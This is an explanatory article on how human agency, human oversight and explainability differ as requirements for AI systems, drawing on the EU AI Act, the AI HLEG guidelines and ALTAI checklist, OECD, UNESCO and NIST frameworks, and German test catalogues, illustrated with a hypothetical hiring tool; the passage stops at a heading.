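# Human agency, human oversight and explainability as separate requirements for AI systems

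## What the three requirements ask for, and for whom

Human agency, human oversight and explainability are requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) systems found in ethics guidelines, laws and technical standards. Human agency is the ability of people who use an AI system, or are subject to it, to make their own informed decisions, free of manipulation and undue dependence. Human oversight means that assigned people monitor the system and can correct, override or stop it to reduce risk. Explainability is the ability of a system, or of those who run it, to give reasons for an output in terms a given audience can understand.

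Human agency, human oversight and explainability protect different people, and a system can meet two of these requirements and still fail the third. People often conflate them, and official texts encourage this. The preamble to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, repeats seven principles from a set of 2019 ethics guidelines. The passage, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 27* page, lists "human agency and oversight" as a single principle and includes explainability under another, transparency. The grouping is understandable because all three requirements concern what people can know and do about a machine's output.

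### The parties

The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguish providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer, which might be a bank or a hospital, uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses a system only for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

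Individual people also have roles alongside these organisations. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) illustrate most of these roles with a hiring tool in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Applicants film themselves answering interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model that its developers trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each candidate's fit from 0 to 100 percent. The user is the hiring manager, who reads the ratings and decides whom to invite. The applicants are the affected persons because the system helps to decide about them, though they never see the ratings screen.

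The hiring manager is also an overseer, who must judge for each applicant whether the rating is fit to use. The other overseers are a technician, who monitors the system's performance across groups of applicants, and compliance officers, who assess whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Gaube and colleagues call these three layers real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In their framework, "user" and "overseer" are roles, so one person can hold both.

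### Human agency

The human agency requirement protects people as decision-makers. Most often these are users, such as a hiring manager given a rating or someone asking a chatbot for advice. The requirement also covers affected persons. An applicant who does not know that software contributed to a rejection is badly placed to decide how to respond.

Much of the requirement concerns design. The system should make it clear that an output comes from an algorithm, leave the user room to reach a different view, and neither manipulate people nor make them dependent on it. The AI HLEG, the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, also places addictive design and disproportionate attachment under this requirement in its 2020 checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*.

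A system fails on human agency when its users' decisions stop being their own, even if nobody has taken away any formal power. That line is hard to draw, because every recommendation influences whoever reads it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) helps a little by separating users who could have reached the same judgement without the system, which only gave them more information, from those who could not. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay is in the second group. The overlay does not manipulate the surgeon, so deep dependence is not in itself a failure of agency. The definition relies on the word "undue" to separate acceptable cases from failures, and people can disagree a good deal about what is undue.

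Some writers use "agency" in another sense. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses it to mean an operator's real authority to override a system, which is part of human oversight. Agency in the sense used here also belongs to people with no oversight role, such as chatbot users, and they can lose it.

Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated output, is one cause of overreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong.

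Appropriate reliance is difficult, as a simple example shows. Suppose a tool sorts 100 applicants into suitable and unsuitable and gets 90 of them right. A recruiter who accepts every verdict will also be right 90 times, but will have overrelied on the tool ten times and judged none of the applicants. A suspicious colleague who overrules 30 verdicts and catches five of the ten errors also reverses 25 correct ones, and ends with only 70 right. Gaube and colleagues rank appropriate reliance as the hardest task, above taking over when a system breaks down and spotting its errors.

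These terms are used loosely. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, define automation bias as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs, which does not separate the cause from the effect. The two seem worth separating because people also accept wrong outputs for reasons that have little to do with deference. The EDPS mentions operators who fear the consequences of an override that later proves mistaken, and training on cognitive bias will not help them much. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the AI Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

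Overreliance also falls under two of the requirements. The AI HLEG places it under human agency, as a threat to the user's autonomy. The AI Act places it under human oversight and requires overseers to remain aware of it. Both placements are reasonable, because a hiring manager who accepts a bad rating without question gives up a decision and also deprives the applicant of a safeguard.

### Human oversight

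Human oversight is meant to protect the people a system might harm, who in most high-stakes uses are affected persons, but the system has to equip the overseer. Under the law's text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk AI system (a category with strict duties, which includes hiring tools) must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These duties are not yet in force. For the group of systems that includes hiring tools, they start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. The preamble adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits it cannot override, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page.

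A stop button is not enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight is there to reduce risk and ask what an overseer would need in order to do so. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: some action is available that would avert the harm. A broken stop button offers only what they call a pseudo-option.
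- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on that action and carry it through. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander undermines this.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Oversight fails if any one of these is missing, and the missing one may have nothing to do with the software. Poland's public employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Client advisers had the authority to override the category, but this gave job seekers little protection. The EDPS reports that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

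Guidelines commonly describe three modes of oversight. In the AI HLEG's definitions, a human-in-the-loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considers neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human-on-the-loop can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. A human-in-command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

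Baum and Laux find the loop vocabulary too ambiguous, so they define human roles by their causal effect on the decision rather than by their position relative to the loop. They call a human in the loop a gate, because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. They call a human on the loop a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can change its course. The difference can look very small on a screen. A computer that acts only once a person approves has a gate, and one that acts unless a person vetoes within a set time has a switch.

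They then depart from the AI HLEG's list by concluding that oversight is always a switch. A person who must click "approve" before anything happens is therefore part of the process and does not become its overseer by clicking. The same person can also be an overseer if they have the preparation and the means to step back and intervene, but the two roles are in tension. Baum and Laux suggest compensating by putting an independent overseer at a higher layer. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the AI HLEG also wants overseers to have specific training. Whichever terms are used, a mandatory click is poor evidence of oversight.

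Timing also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish between limits that people set in advance, intervention before an output takes effect, and later review. A weekly audit may improve next month's hiring, but it comes too late for the applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected on Monday.

### Explainability

Explainability has several audiences, and an explanation that satisfies one can be useless to another. An overseer wants to know whether to trust a particular output, while an affected person wants to know why the decision went against them and whether they have grounds to dispute it. The AI HLEG says that those directly and indirectly affected should, as far as possible, get an explanation that allows them to contest the decision. The EDPS likewise asks that the explanation be good enough for the person to understand, review and challenge the outcome.

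A system can fail on explainability if no one gives reasons for its outputs, if the reasons don't reach the people who need them, or if those people can't use them, as when a rejected applicant receives a table of statistical weights. For some models, no one can say why a given input led to a given output. The AI HLEG accepts this and asks for substitutes, including good records and candid statements of what the system can and cannot do.

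Those substitutes belong to transparency, the wider duty to disclose information about a system, including records, explanations, and statements of its abilities and limits. Traceability, the part that concerns records, is the ability to follow a piece of data through every stage up to the decision. Interpretability has no settled meaning. The AI HLEG uses it to mean that an outside observer can understand some element of a system. A draft by the US standards agency NIST (2021) instead linked it to whether people can use an output to make a meaningful decision, and reserved explainability for whether they can easily understand how the model operates. NIST's later framework, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists "explainable and interpretable" separately from "accountable and transparent", whereas the European texts place explainability within transparency.

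Suppose the hiring tool rates an applicant at 62. Traceability means that the employer can find the recording, transcript and model version that produced the score. Interpretability, in NIST's sense, means that the hiring manager knows what a 62 implies for the decision about the applicant. Explainability means that somebody can tell the applicant why the score was 62 and not 80. Transparency includes all three, as well as telling applicants that software rates them and telling the employer how often the software is wrong.

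### One hiring tool in three versions

Suppose now that the tool turns its ratings into a shortlist, and that an employer could buy it in three versions.

Version one explains its ratings but fails on human oversight. Recruiters see which answers raised or lowered each rating, and rejected applicants receive the same account in plain language. But the shortlist goes straight into the interview calendar, and nobody at the employer can change it or switch the tool off. Gaube and colleagues note that poor audio leads to transcription errors, which are more common for people whose first language is not English and can lower the rating. An applicant could see from the explanation that the software had garbled a good answer and write to the recruiter, who would be unable to change the shortlist even if they agreed.

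In version two, the recruiter can overrule any rating or suspend the tool, and gets a warning when a transcript looks unreliable. Rejected applicants get a one-line rejection with no reasons. If the recruiter misses a garbled transcript, the applicant knows what they actually said but has no stated reason to dispute. This is a failure of explainability however much the recruiter can see, because the applicant is a separate audience. Carefully documented oversight can still leave this gap. In the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues document, three layers of overseers have defined duties and the hiring manager has to communicate with rejected applicants, but nothing specifies that applicants should learn why they were rejected. The template is meant for documenting oversight, so this omission is not a flaw in it.

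Version three has both the override and the reasons, plus a large button that accepts the whole shortlist at once. To remove a name, the recruiter must open another page, type a justification, and watch a personal "deviation rate" go up. After a few weeks the recruiters accept every suggestion. They still have their formal power, but the screen's design has led them to stop using it, which is a failure of human agency. Oversight suffers too, since the recruiters are also the real-time overseers. An inspector who checked only for an override function and for letters to applicants would pass this version. A technician might notice that overrides had fallen to zero, but a very accurate tool could produce the same figure.

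### How the requirements depend on one another

An overseer needs some understanding of the system to intervene without guessing. This is the condition of epistemic access, and Sterz and colleagues mention explainability as one measure that could arguably improve it. Other measures can also help. In the hiring case, the warning about unreliable transcripts gives the recruiter a good reason to ignore a rating without explaining the rating. Gaube and colleagues say only that explainability "may" be a prerequisite for effective oversight, and add that it does not guarantee meaningful understanding.

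The EDPS goes further and lists the belief that explanations improve oversight among the assumptions it considers flawed. It argues that explanations tend to describe how a system handles routine cases, while overseers matter most in unusual ones, where a fluent account can create false confidence. If so, an explanation meant to support oversight could increase overreliance and damage human agency as well. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

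The dependence also runs the other way, because an explanation is of little use to someone with no power to act on it, as the applicant in version one found. That applicant could still buy a better microphone, apply elsewhere or take the explanation to a lawyer. But to get this particular decision changed, the applicant needs someone inside the organisation who has the authority to reverse it and still makes their own judgements. The strength of these links probably varies with the system and the people around it, and cannot be determined from any of the definitions.

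## The European expert group's guidelines and checklist

The European grouping of the three requirements goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG). The group began work in June 2018 with 52 people from civil society, academia and industry, according to its website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Its guidelines and checklist are not binding, though the EU AI Act later turned some of the same ideas into legal duties.

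### From principles to requirements

The High-Level Expert Group on AI at first kept agency and oversight apart. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) contained ten requirements, including one on "governance of AI autonomy", with human oversight in brackets, and another on respect for human autonomy. "Autonomy" meant the machine's independence in the first requirement and the person's in the second. The more independently a system operates, the more testing and the stricter governance the draft said it needs. On human autonomy, the group worried about personalised "nudging" that steers people's choices, and wanted systems to serve the preferences and the idea of wellbeing that users set for themselves.

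Human agency and human oversight were already hard to separate. The group wrote under oversight that users, particularly at work, must be free to depart from a system's recommendation, though this freedom protects the user's own judgement at least as much as it protects anyone else.

The draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the final guidelines followed on 8 April 2019. They have three layers, which Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, sets out. The first consists of four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. (The draft had a fifth, doing good.) The second turns these values into seven requirements that a team can build towards:

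- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness, which includes safety
- privacy and the proper handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, which includes diversity and non-discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

The third layer is a list of questions for developers and deployers.

Explicability is one of the four principles, but explainability is not one of the seven requirements. The High-Level Expert Group on AI took the term "explicability" from a 2018 article by Luciano Floridi, one of its members, and colleagues. The article used it to cover both intelligibility and explainability, to capture a need for both transparency and accountability. The guidelines made transparency and accountability separate requirements. They put explainability, which concerns the reasons for a decision, under transparency, and a person's means of getting a wrong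 decision corrected under accountability, three headings later.

The checklist's glossary helps explain why agency and oversight share a requirement. In it, the AI HLEG describes oversight as helping to ensure that a system does not undermine human autonomy or have other adverse effects, which makes oversight largely a way of protecting agency. That description fits people who oversee a system they use themselves. It fits less well with the technician in the hiring example, who might suspend the tool because it underrates one group of applicants. The technician is protecting those applicants' chances of an interview, not anyone's capacity to decide. Such cases have to come under "other adverse effects", although they are the main reason for having overseers in most high-stakes uses.

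The guidelines came with a first version of the question list, which the group piloted from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group collected comments through two questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents, through an open channel on the Commission's AI Alliance platform, and in fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. Participants raised problems with the list's feasibility, content and structure, and with its relation to existing rules. In response, the High-Level Expert Group on AI shortened the list, made its wording more consistent, used fewer adjectives open to interpretation, and tried to remove overlapping and duplicate questions. It published the result on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype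 web tool.

### The questions on agency and oversight

The AI HLEG recommends that a mixed team complete the checklist, and suggests including designers, developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. Before the team starts, the organisation should assess the system's effects on fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. The questions refer to "end-users", who work with the system or talk to it, and "subjects", the group's word for affected persons.

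The checklist has fourteen questions on human agency, counting follow-ups. Most come in pairs, one on whether the system could cause a certain problem and one on what the organisation has done about it. The first problem is confusion. People may not realise that a decision or advice came from an algorithm, or they may mistake the system for a human. In both cases the follow-up is whether the organisation tells them.

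The group next asks about overreliance and whether there are procedures to prevent it. It then asks about any other unintended and undesirable interference with a person's decision-making. A hiring tool that always lists its highest-rated candidate first might fall under this last question, since a manager could come to favour the first name without looking at the rating.

The remaining questions are about whether the system simulates social interaction and whether it could create attachment, stimulate addictive behaviour or manipulate people. Each of these three risks has its own follow-up question. Organisations should "minimise" the risk of addiction and "mitigate" that of manipulation, but for attachment the group asks only about measures to deal with the consequences if it becomes disproportionate. The group evidently does not regard all attachment to a machine as harmful, and it leaves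 the organisation to decide when attachment becomes disproportionate. A team working on a hiring tool could dismiss most of these questions quickly, but for a companion chatbot they are probably the most important on the list.

The checklist has five items on human oversight. For the first, the team ticks as many descriptions of the system as apply: self-learning or autonomous, human in the loop, human on the loop, or human in command. The other four cover whether the overseers have had specific training in oversight, whether there are mechanisms to detect and respond to adverse effects on users or affected persons, whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether the organisation has taken extra control measures if the system learns or acts autonomously.

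The boxes record which arrangement an organisation has chosen, but the questions give little help in judging whether it works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues named four conditions for effective oversight, and the checklist partly covers two. A stop button gives overseers some causal power, and training and detection give them some knowledge of the risks. No question covers whether overseers have enough time, can stay attentive or want to intervene.

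The questions also omit the most ordinary form of intervention, overriding a single decision. The AI HLEG includes this ability in its definition of human-in-command, but the corresponding question is about aborting an operation. A recruiter who disagrees with one rating needs a way to change it, and shutting down the tool is a poor substitute.

The glossary contains a useful rule that is missing from the oversight questions. Other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it requires. An organisation that cannot have a person oversee every decision therefore has to do more work before release. The group does not specify how much more, so that is a matter of judgement.

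### The questions on transparency

Transparency has three subheadings. Under traceability, the organisation should be able to trace a decision back to the data and to the model or rules that produced it. It should keep logs and continuously check the quality of the system's inputs and outputs. The AI HLEG gives the example of a faulty sensor, which an automated check on the input data could detect before the system acts on the readings.

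The checklist has only two questions on explainability. The first is whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and the second is whether it continuously surveys users on whether they understand those decisions. The second question is demanding because it makes explainability depend partly on the users.

In its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI defined explainability as the capability to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by which a system decides. A system might meet that definition if an engineer had its source code and good records. Under the 2020 glossary, a system is instead explainable if someone can describe its workings in non-technical terms to a person without specialist skills. A survey of users is still a weak test of whether they understand a system, since they can feel sure they do and be wrong. Asking them to predict how the output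 would change if one input changed would give better evidence.

Both questions cover only users, which seems to be the most serious gap in the transparency part of the list. The introduction to these questions includes the AI HLEG's call for explanations that let affected people contest a decision, but the questions do not mention those people. An employer could explain every rating to its hiring managers, survey them each quarter and truthfully answer yes to both questions, while giving rejected applicants no reasons. The glossary does not fill this gap, because it defines a user as someone who uses, supports or maintains the product, and gives administrators and technicians as examples.

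The third subheading, communication, covers what a system is for and how far people can trust it. The organisation checks whether users of a chatbot know that it is not human, and whether they can find out the purpose, criteria and limitations of its decisions. It also checks whether it has described the system's benefits, technical limits and risks, including the level of accuracy or the error rate, and supplied training material and disclaimers. These questions matter for reliance because a recruiter who knows that a tool is wrong one time in ten has a reason to check its ratings, though the error rate does not show which ones are wrong.

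### Where the headings overlap

Some duplication remained after the pilot. Whether people know they are dealing with an AI system comes up under both agency and communication. This may be partly because different members of the AI HLEG revised the two requirements. Joanna Goodey and Fredrik Heintz worked on agency and oversight, while Mária Bieliková, Ieva Martinkenaite and Ursula Pachl worked on transparency.

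There is also a substantive reason to ask the question twice. In its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI argued that if people cannot tell humans from machines, whoever controls the machines could manipulate people on an unprecedented scale, and it listed attachment among the other possible consequences of such confusion. Both are concerns about agency, whereas under communication the same disclosure gives users a basic fact they need to judge an answer.

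The two versions also differ in scope. The communication question covers interactive systems and their users, while the agency questions also cover other people affected by a decision, even when nobody interacts with a machine. For example, only the agency questions cover a rejected job applicant who never used a chatbot and does not know that software rated the interview. An organisation that deleted the agency questions as duplicates would no longer check for such cases.

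Because the checklist places overreliance under agency, its oversight questions do not prompt an organisation to check whether overseers also defer to the system. That makes little difference for a hiring manager, who is both user and overseer. But the questions would not cover a supervisor who reviews a sample of ratings every month and never uses the tool, though that supervisor could defer to it just as easily. The overreliance questions also leave out the applicant who misses an interview because someone else trusted the system too much.

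Related questions appear throughout the rest of the list. The AI HLEG asks about the loss of workers' skills under societal well-being, though people who have lost a skill are also less able to notice a machine's mistakes. It asks about communicating accuracy under both technical robustness and transparency, but only the robustness version mentions affected persons. Under accountability, it asks about "redress by design", meaning procedures planned from the start for detecting and correcting wrong decisions. The applicant in version one of the hiring tool had an explanation but no such procedure. A team that divides the seven requirements among seven people could easily miss these connections.

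### When nobody can explain the output

The AI HLEG does not rule out "black boxes", systems whose outputs nobody can explain, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. It names three substitutes for explanation: good records, candid statements about the system, and auditability, which means that internal or external examiners can assess the algorithm, the data and the design process.

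In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that traceability can show how a system's decision came about, even when it cannot show why the system reached it, and that this helps people work out why a decision was wrong.

Suppose nobody can explain why the hiring tool gave an applicant a score of 62. The records might still show that the transcript was garbled, and the applicant could then ask for a new one. An auditor who compared thousands of records might find that the tool scores people with poor microphones too low. The employer could warn applicants about this beforehand and let them record their answers again. But none of these measures would tell an applicant with a perfect transcript and a low score what to dispute. These substitutes for an explanation are good at exposing faulty inputs and patterns of error, but much weaker at justifying a single judgement.

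The AI HLEG says that how much explanation a system needs depends on the context and on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. More people would object to an unexplained refusal of medical treatment than to an unexplained song recommendation. The group sets no threshold between such cases, and it does not identify any kind of decision for which a black box is unacceptable whatever substitutes are used. The checklist also does little to ensure that teams use those substitutes. If a team answers no to the first explainability question, there is no follow-up question about which substitutes it has chosen. The questions on records and audits appear under other headings and are not linked to that answer.

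### How other frameworks divide the same ground

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, adopted its principles in May 2019, a few weeks after the European guidelines appeared. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a political commitment without legal force. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles more widely on 3 May 2024. Its 2026 copy of the text lists no later revision.

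The 2024 changes affected all three requirements. Among the examples of safeguards, the revised text replaced "capacity for human determination" with "capacity for human agency and oversight", and linked it to risks from misuse and from uses outside a system's intended purpose. A new clause under robustness, security and safety calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. In its report to ministers, the OECD (2024) connected this change with discussions, including at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, about humans losing control of AI systems. The OECD also moved traceability from robustness to accountability, on the grounds that keeping records serves all the principles.

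In 2019 the OECD said that people who wanted to challenge an adverse outcome should get plain information about the factors and logic behind the decision. In 2024 it extended this to everyone affected, but only "where feasible and useful", which gives organisations more room to say that they cannot provide an explanation. People who want to challenge an output should still get information that enables them to do so, but the OECD no longer specifies what that information must contain.

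UNESCO adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* on 23 November 2021. It opens by recognising that AI influences human thinking, interaction and decision-making. UNESCO's summary flyer lists "human oversight and determination" as the sixth of the Recommendation's ten principles, and transparency and explainability as the seventh. "Determination" is probably the nearest equivalent to agency, given that the OECD used the same word before 2024. The ninth principle, awareness and literacy, is also relevant to agency, because people who know little about AI are less able to make informed decisions about it.

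Unlike the European guidelines, NIST's voluntary risk management framework of 2023 does not name agency or oversight among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST mentions human intervention under safety, as one way to deal with a system that departs from its expected behaviour, and elsewhere asks organisations to define and document their processes for human oversight. It lists explainability separately from transparency and gives it more prominence than the European list does.

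| Framework | Human agency | Human oversight | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI HLEG, 2019–2020 | Shares the first requirement with oversight | Shares the first requirement with agency | Under transparency, beside traceability and communication |
| OECD, 2019 wording | "Human determination", a safeguard under human-centred values and fairness | No separate mention | Shares a principle with transparency |
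| OECD, 2024 wording | Named with oversight as a safeguard under human rights and democratic values | Named with agency; override and shutdown under robustness, security and safety | Shares a principle with transparency; traceability under accountability |
| UNESCO, 2021 | "Determination", in one principle with oversight | In one principle with determination | Shares a principle with transparency |
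| NIST, 2023 | No characteristic of its own | No characteristic of its own; human intervention under safety | Shares a characteristic with interpretability, apart from transparency |

These differences are mostly in which heading each framework puts a topic under, and they do not show that one body cares more about oversight than another. But they cause problems for an organisation that tries to meet several frameworks by matching headings. Its traceability records would satisfy part of "transparency" in Europe and part of "accountability" at the OECD. A report on NIST's seven characteristics might cover explanations at length but include almost nothing on whether users still make their own decisions.

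### What a completed checklist proves

An organisation that fills in the ALTAI assesses itself. It chooses who answers, and the document does not require it to attach evidence or let anyone check the result. Many questions begin with "Did you", and an organisation can answer yes after a year of testing or after one afternoon's training. The employer that bought the hiring tool with the accept-all button could answer yes to every question on oversight, even though its recruiters accepted every suggestion. The recruiters had training, the tool had a stop button, and a technician watched for adverse effects.

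The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) claimed less for the checklist than this criticism assumes. It called the list an initial approach to evaluation, intended to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and expressly did not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. Under accountability, the list includes a question about whether independent third parties could audit the system. The group had already warned in the draft that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" and that no assessment list would ever be exhaustive. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, likewise describe the ALTAI as a self-assessment tool for organisations.

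This reply has some merit. A team that has never considered whether its product could foster attachment may benefit from having to answer the question, even if nobody outside the company reads the answer. But the list has sometimes been described officially in stronger terms. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's website presents it as a way to help assess whether a system "complies" with the requirements. The European Commission wrote that the list would help ensure that users benefit from AI without exposure to unnecessary risks. A buyer who read those pages might take a completed list for a kind of certificate.

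The pilot gathered opinions about the questions but did not measure whether the systems improved, so it cannot show how useful the reflection is. The group also intended the checklist to be flexible. Organisations may leave out elements they consider irrelevant to their sector, and an organisation with something to hide could use that freedom to drop awkward questions. For an outsider, a completed ALTAI is therefore most useful as a list of things to ask about. A buyer could request the error rates, override logs and user survey results, which is closer to the approach of the German test catalogues that later built on the same seven requirements.

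## German test catalogues for AI products

Test catalogues written in Germany since 2021 require a team to show evidence that an outsider can inspect, whereas a team can answer an ALTAI question with a bare yes. The most detailed catalogue is *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS). It is the English version of a text from July 2021 and is written for developers and assessors of AI systems. It adapts the AI HLEG's seven requirements into six "dimensions": fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

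### How an assessment works

The team first gives each dimension a "protection requirement" of low, medium or high, depending on the damage a failure could cause. A dimension rated low needs no further examination. Reliability can never get a low rating, because anyone who did not mind wrong outputs could use a random generator instead.

For each remaining dimension, the work has four steps:

1. The team analyses what could go wrong in this particular application, and for whom.
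2. It sets objectives, with criteria that let someone else check whether it has met them. The criteria should be numerical where possible.
3. It takes measures along the system's life cycle, which may concern the data, the AI component, the surrounding software or the system's operation.
4. It argues that these measures together meet the criteria, and records any that they do not meet.

Each measure has a label for the evidence it needs: a document, a test report, a process description, or a combination. An assessor can judge this evidence as it stands or run independent tests, which give more assurance.

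Poretschkin and colleagues set no general pass marks, because a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. For machine translation, they cite recommended minimum scores of 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with a human translation. For most other properties, the team has to choose its own threshold and justify it. This flexibility is probably unavoidable in a catalogue for every kind of machine learning, but it lets the organisation under assessment set many of the thresholds it has to meet. An external assessor can reject a weak justification, but a self-assessment relies entirely on the team's honesty.

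A system can still pass if it misses a criterion. At the end, the assessor compares the dimensions and may accept a gap if the team can show that a trade-off made it unavoidable. For example, publishing more about how a system works can help attackers.

### Autonomy and control

This dimension covers human agency and human oversight together. Poretschkin and colleagues start from a conflict between the system's autonomy and the user's. They reason that the more a system does without asking, the less freedom its users have to act. The protection requirement therefore depends on how strongly the system affects people's ability to perceive a situation and act on it. The requirement is low for software that identifies bird calls, medium for a personalised news stream, and high for a system that alters a carer's voice so that patients with dementia believe a relative is speaking.

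Bodily injury and property damage count for little in this rating, although human oversight under the AI Act is meant to prevent harm. The catalogue covers most physical dangers under safety and security, which has its own measures for human intervention.

One of the dimension's two risk areas concerns how people and the system divide tasks. The team describes what the system might prevent users from doing. For instance, a lane-keeping system that does not recognise orange markings could stop a driver from following a diversion at roadworks. The team also describes what would happen if someone switched the system off, and whether users could take over at short notice, even after years of relying on it. This usefully adds to the usual question about a stop button, since an organisation that cannot work without a system will hesitate to stop it.

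The team then assigns the system to one of four levels of control:

- Human control: the system only assists, and people decide on every further step.
- Human-in-the-loop: the system is partly autonomous but cannot complete a task without human operation or confirmation.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system works almost alone in normal conditions, while people supervise it and can correct its decisions afterwards.
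- Human-out-of-the-loop: people decide only whether to use the system and how to set it up, as with a robot vacuum cleaner.

Automated lending counts as human-on-the-loop if staff can override a decision later. A bank could therefore claim this level even if nobody looks at the applications its system refuses. Besides choosing a level, the team must specify what it means in practice, including how people check outputs and how users and affected persons can complain.

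Under the sample measures, the team documents when a user may decline to use the system or correct its decision, and who has permission to overwrite an output. It sets up a complaints process and states whether a complaint can lead to a shutdown. It also writes shutdown scenarios, stating who stops the system, on what grounds, and how the organisation copes without it. One possible scenario is discrimination that the team cannot fix immediately. The measures on correcting outputs fill a gap in the ALTAI's oversight questions.

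The other risk area, informing and empowering users and affected persons, includes overreliance. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that users who overestimate a system may supervise it too little, leaving it with more autonomy than intended. A tool that the team classified as human-in-the-loop can in effect end up with less human oversight than that level requires, without any change to its software.

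The team also has to analyse whether the interface encourages excessive trust or emotional attachment. An assessor of the third hiring tool would have to consider how its accept-all button affects recruiters. But the remedies mostly involve informing users. The team tells them about automation bias, gives them reliability figures, explains how to check an output against independent sources, and reviews the manual at least once a year. It may add training and knowledge tests, but recruiters could pass a test on automation bias and still use the accept-all button.

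The evidence labels have the same weakness, since the measures in this dimension require documents and processes but no test reports. Before a system goes into operation, an assessor may only be able to confirm that a supervision process exists on paper. For systems already in use, Poretschkin and colleagues want assessors to investigate whether the planned processes work. They leave out the loss of skills and the blurring of responsibility for decisions, which they consider too broad for a product test.

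### Transparency for different audiences

In the transparency dimension, explainability means describing how the system produced a particular output, and interpretability means understanding the model as a whole. Whether people know they are dealing with an AI system falls under the autonomy and control dimension.

The protection requirement depends on whether a lack of transparency would make the system less safe or less useful, or would break a rule. A medical diagnosis that nobody can trace rates high, while a door that opens by face recognition rates low because a guard who doubts the result can look at the person. Poretschkin and colleagues rate a system for customer queries, such as those about credit, as medium because staff would find it harder to give a satisfactory answer. These reasons mostly concern the organisation that uses the system. A person's interest in contesting a decision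 raises the rating to high only if the lack of an explanation would breach a law or another relevant guideline.

Of the four risk areas, one is for users and affected persons, one is for experts, and the other two cover auditability and changes over time. A heat map showing which of a patient's blood values mattered most to a diagnosis can help a doctor but would probably mean nothing to the patient. The team should therefore match explanations to each group's knowledge.

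One possible criterion for explanations to users and affected persons is that a significant share of test participants with similar qualifications confirm they are clear. The explanations should also reflect the model's errors and help people notice inputs outside the system's range, such as a photograph of a knee in a tool that looks for cataracts. A team that does not use a model people can follow directly, such as a decision tree, must justify that choice. It can then use other techniques, including counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the input would have altered the output. The team also needs a tested process for answering questions about outputs, or a reason for not having one.

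Experts need to know whether an explanation describes the model at all, and the catalogue includes a check for this. Engineers randomly shuffle the labels on an image classifier's training pictures and train it again. The new model has learned something very different from the original, so heat maps of the two models' decisions should differ. If the maps look much the same, the explanation method is probably picking out edges in the picture and reveals little about how the model makes decisions. Users might still find such a map clear, so a survey of users would not expose the fault.

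Users and affected persons still share a risk area, and the team may conclude that an explanation suitable for users would be excessive for affected persons. An employer could use this to justify giving rejected applicants no reasons, but it would at least have to document that justification, and an assessor could challenge it.

### VDE SPEC 90012

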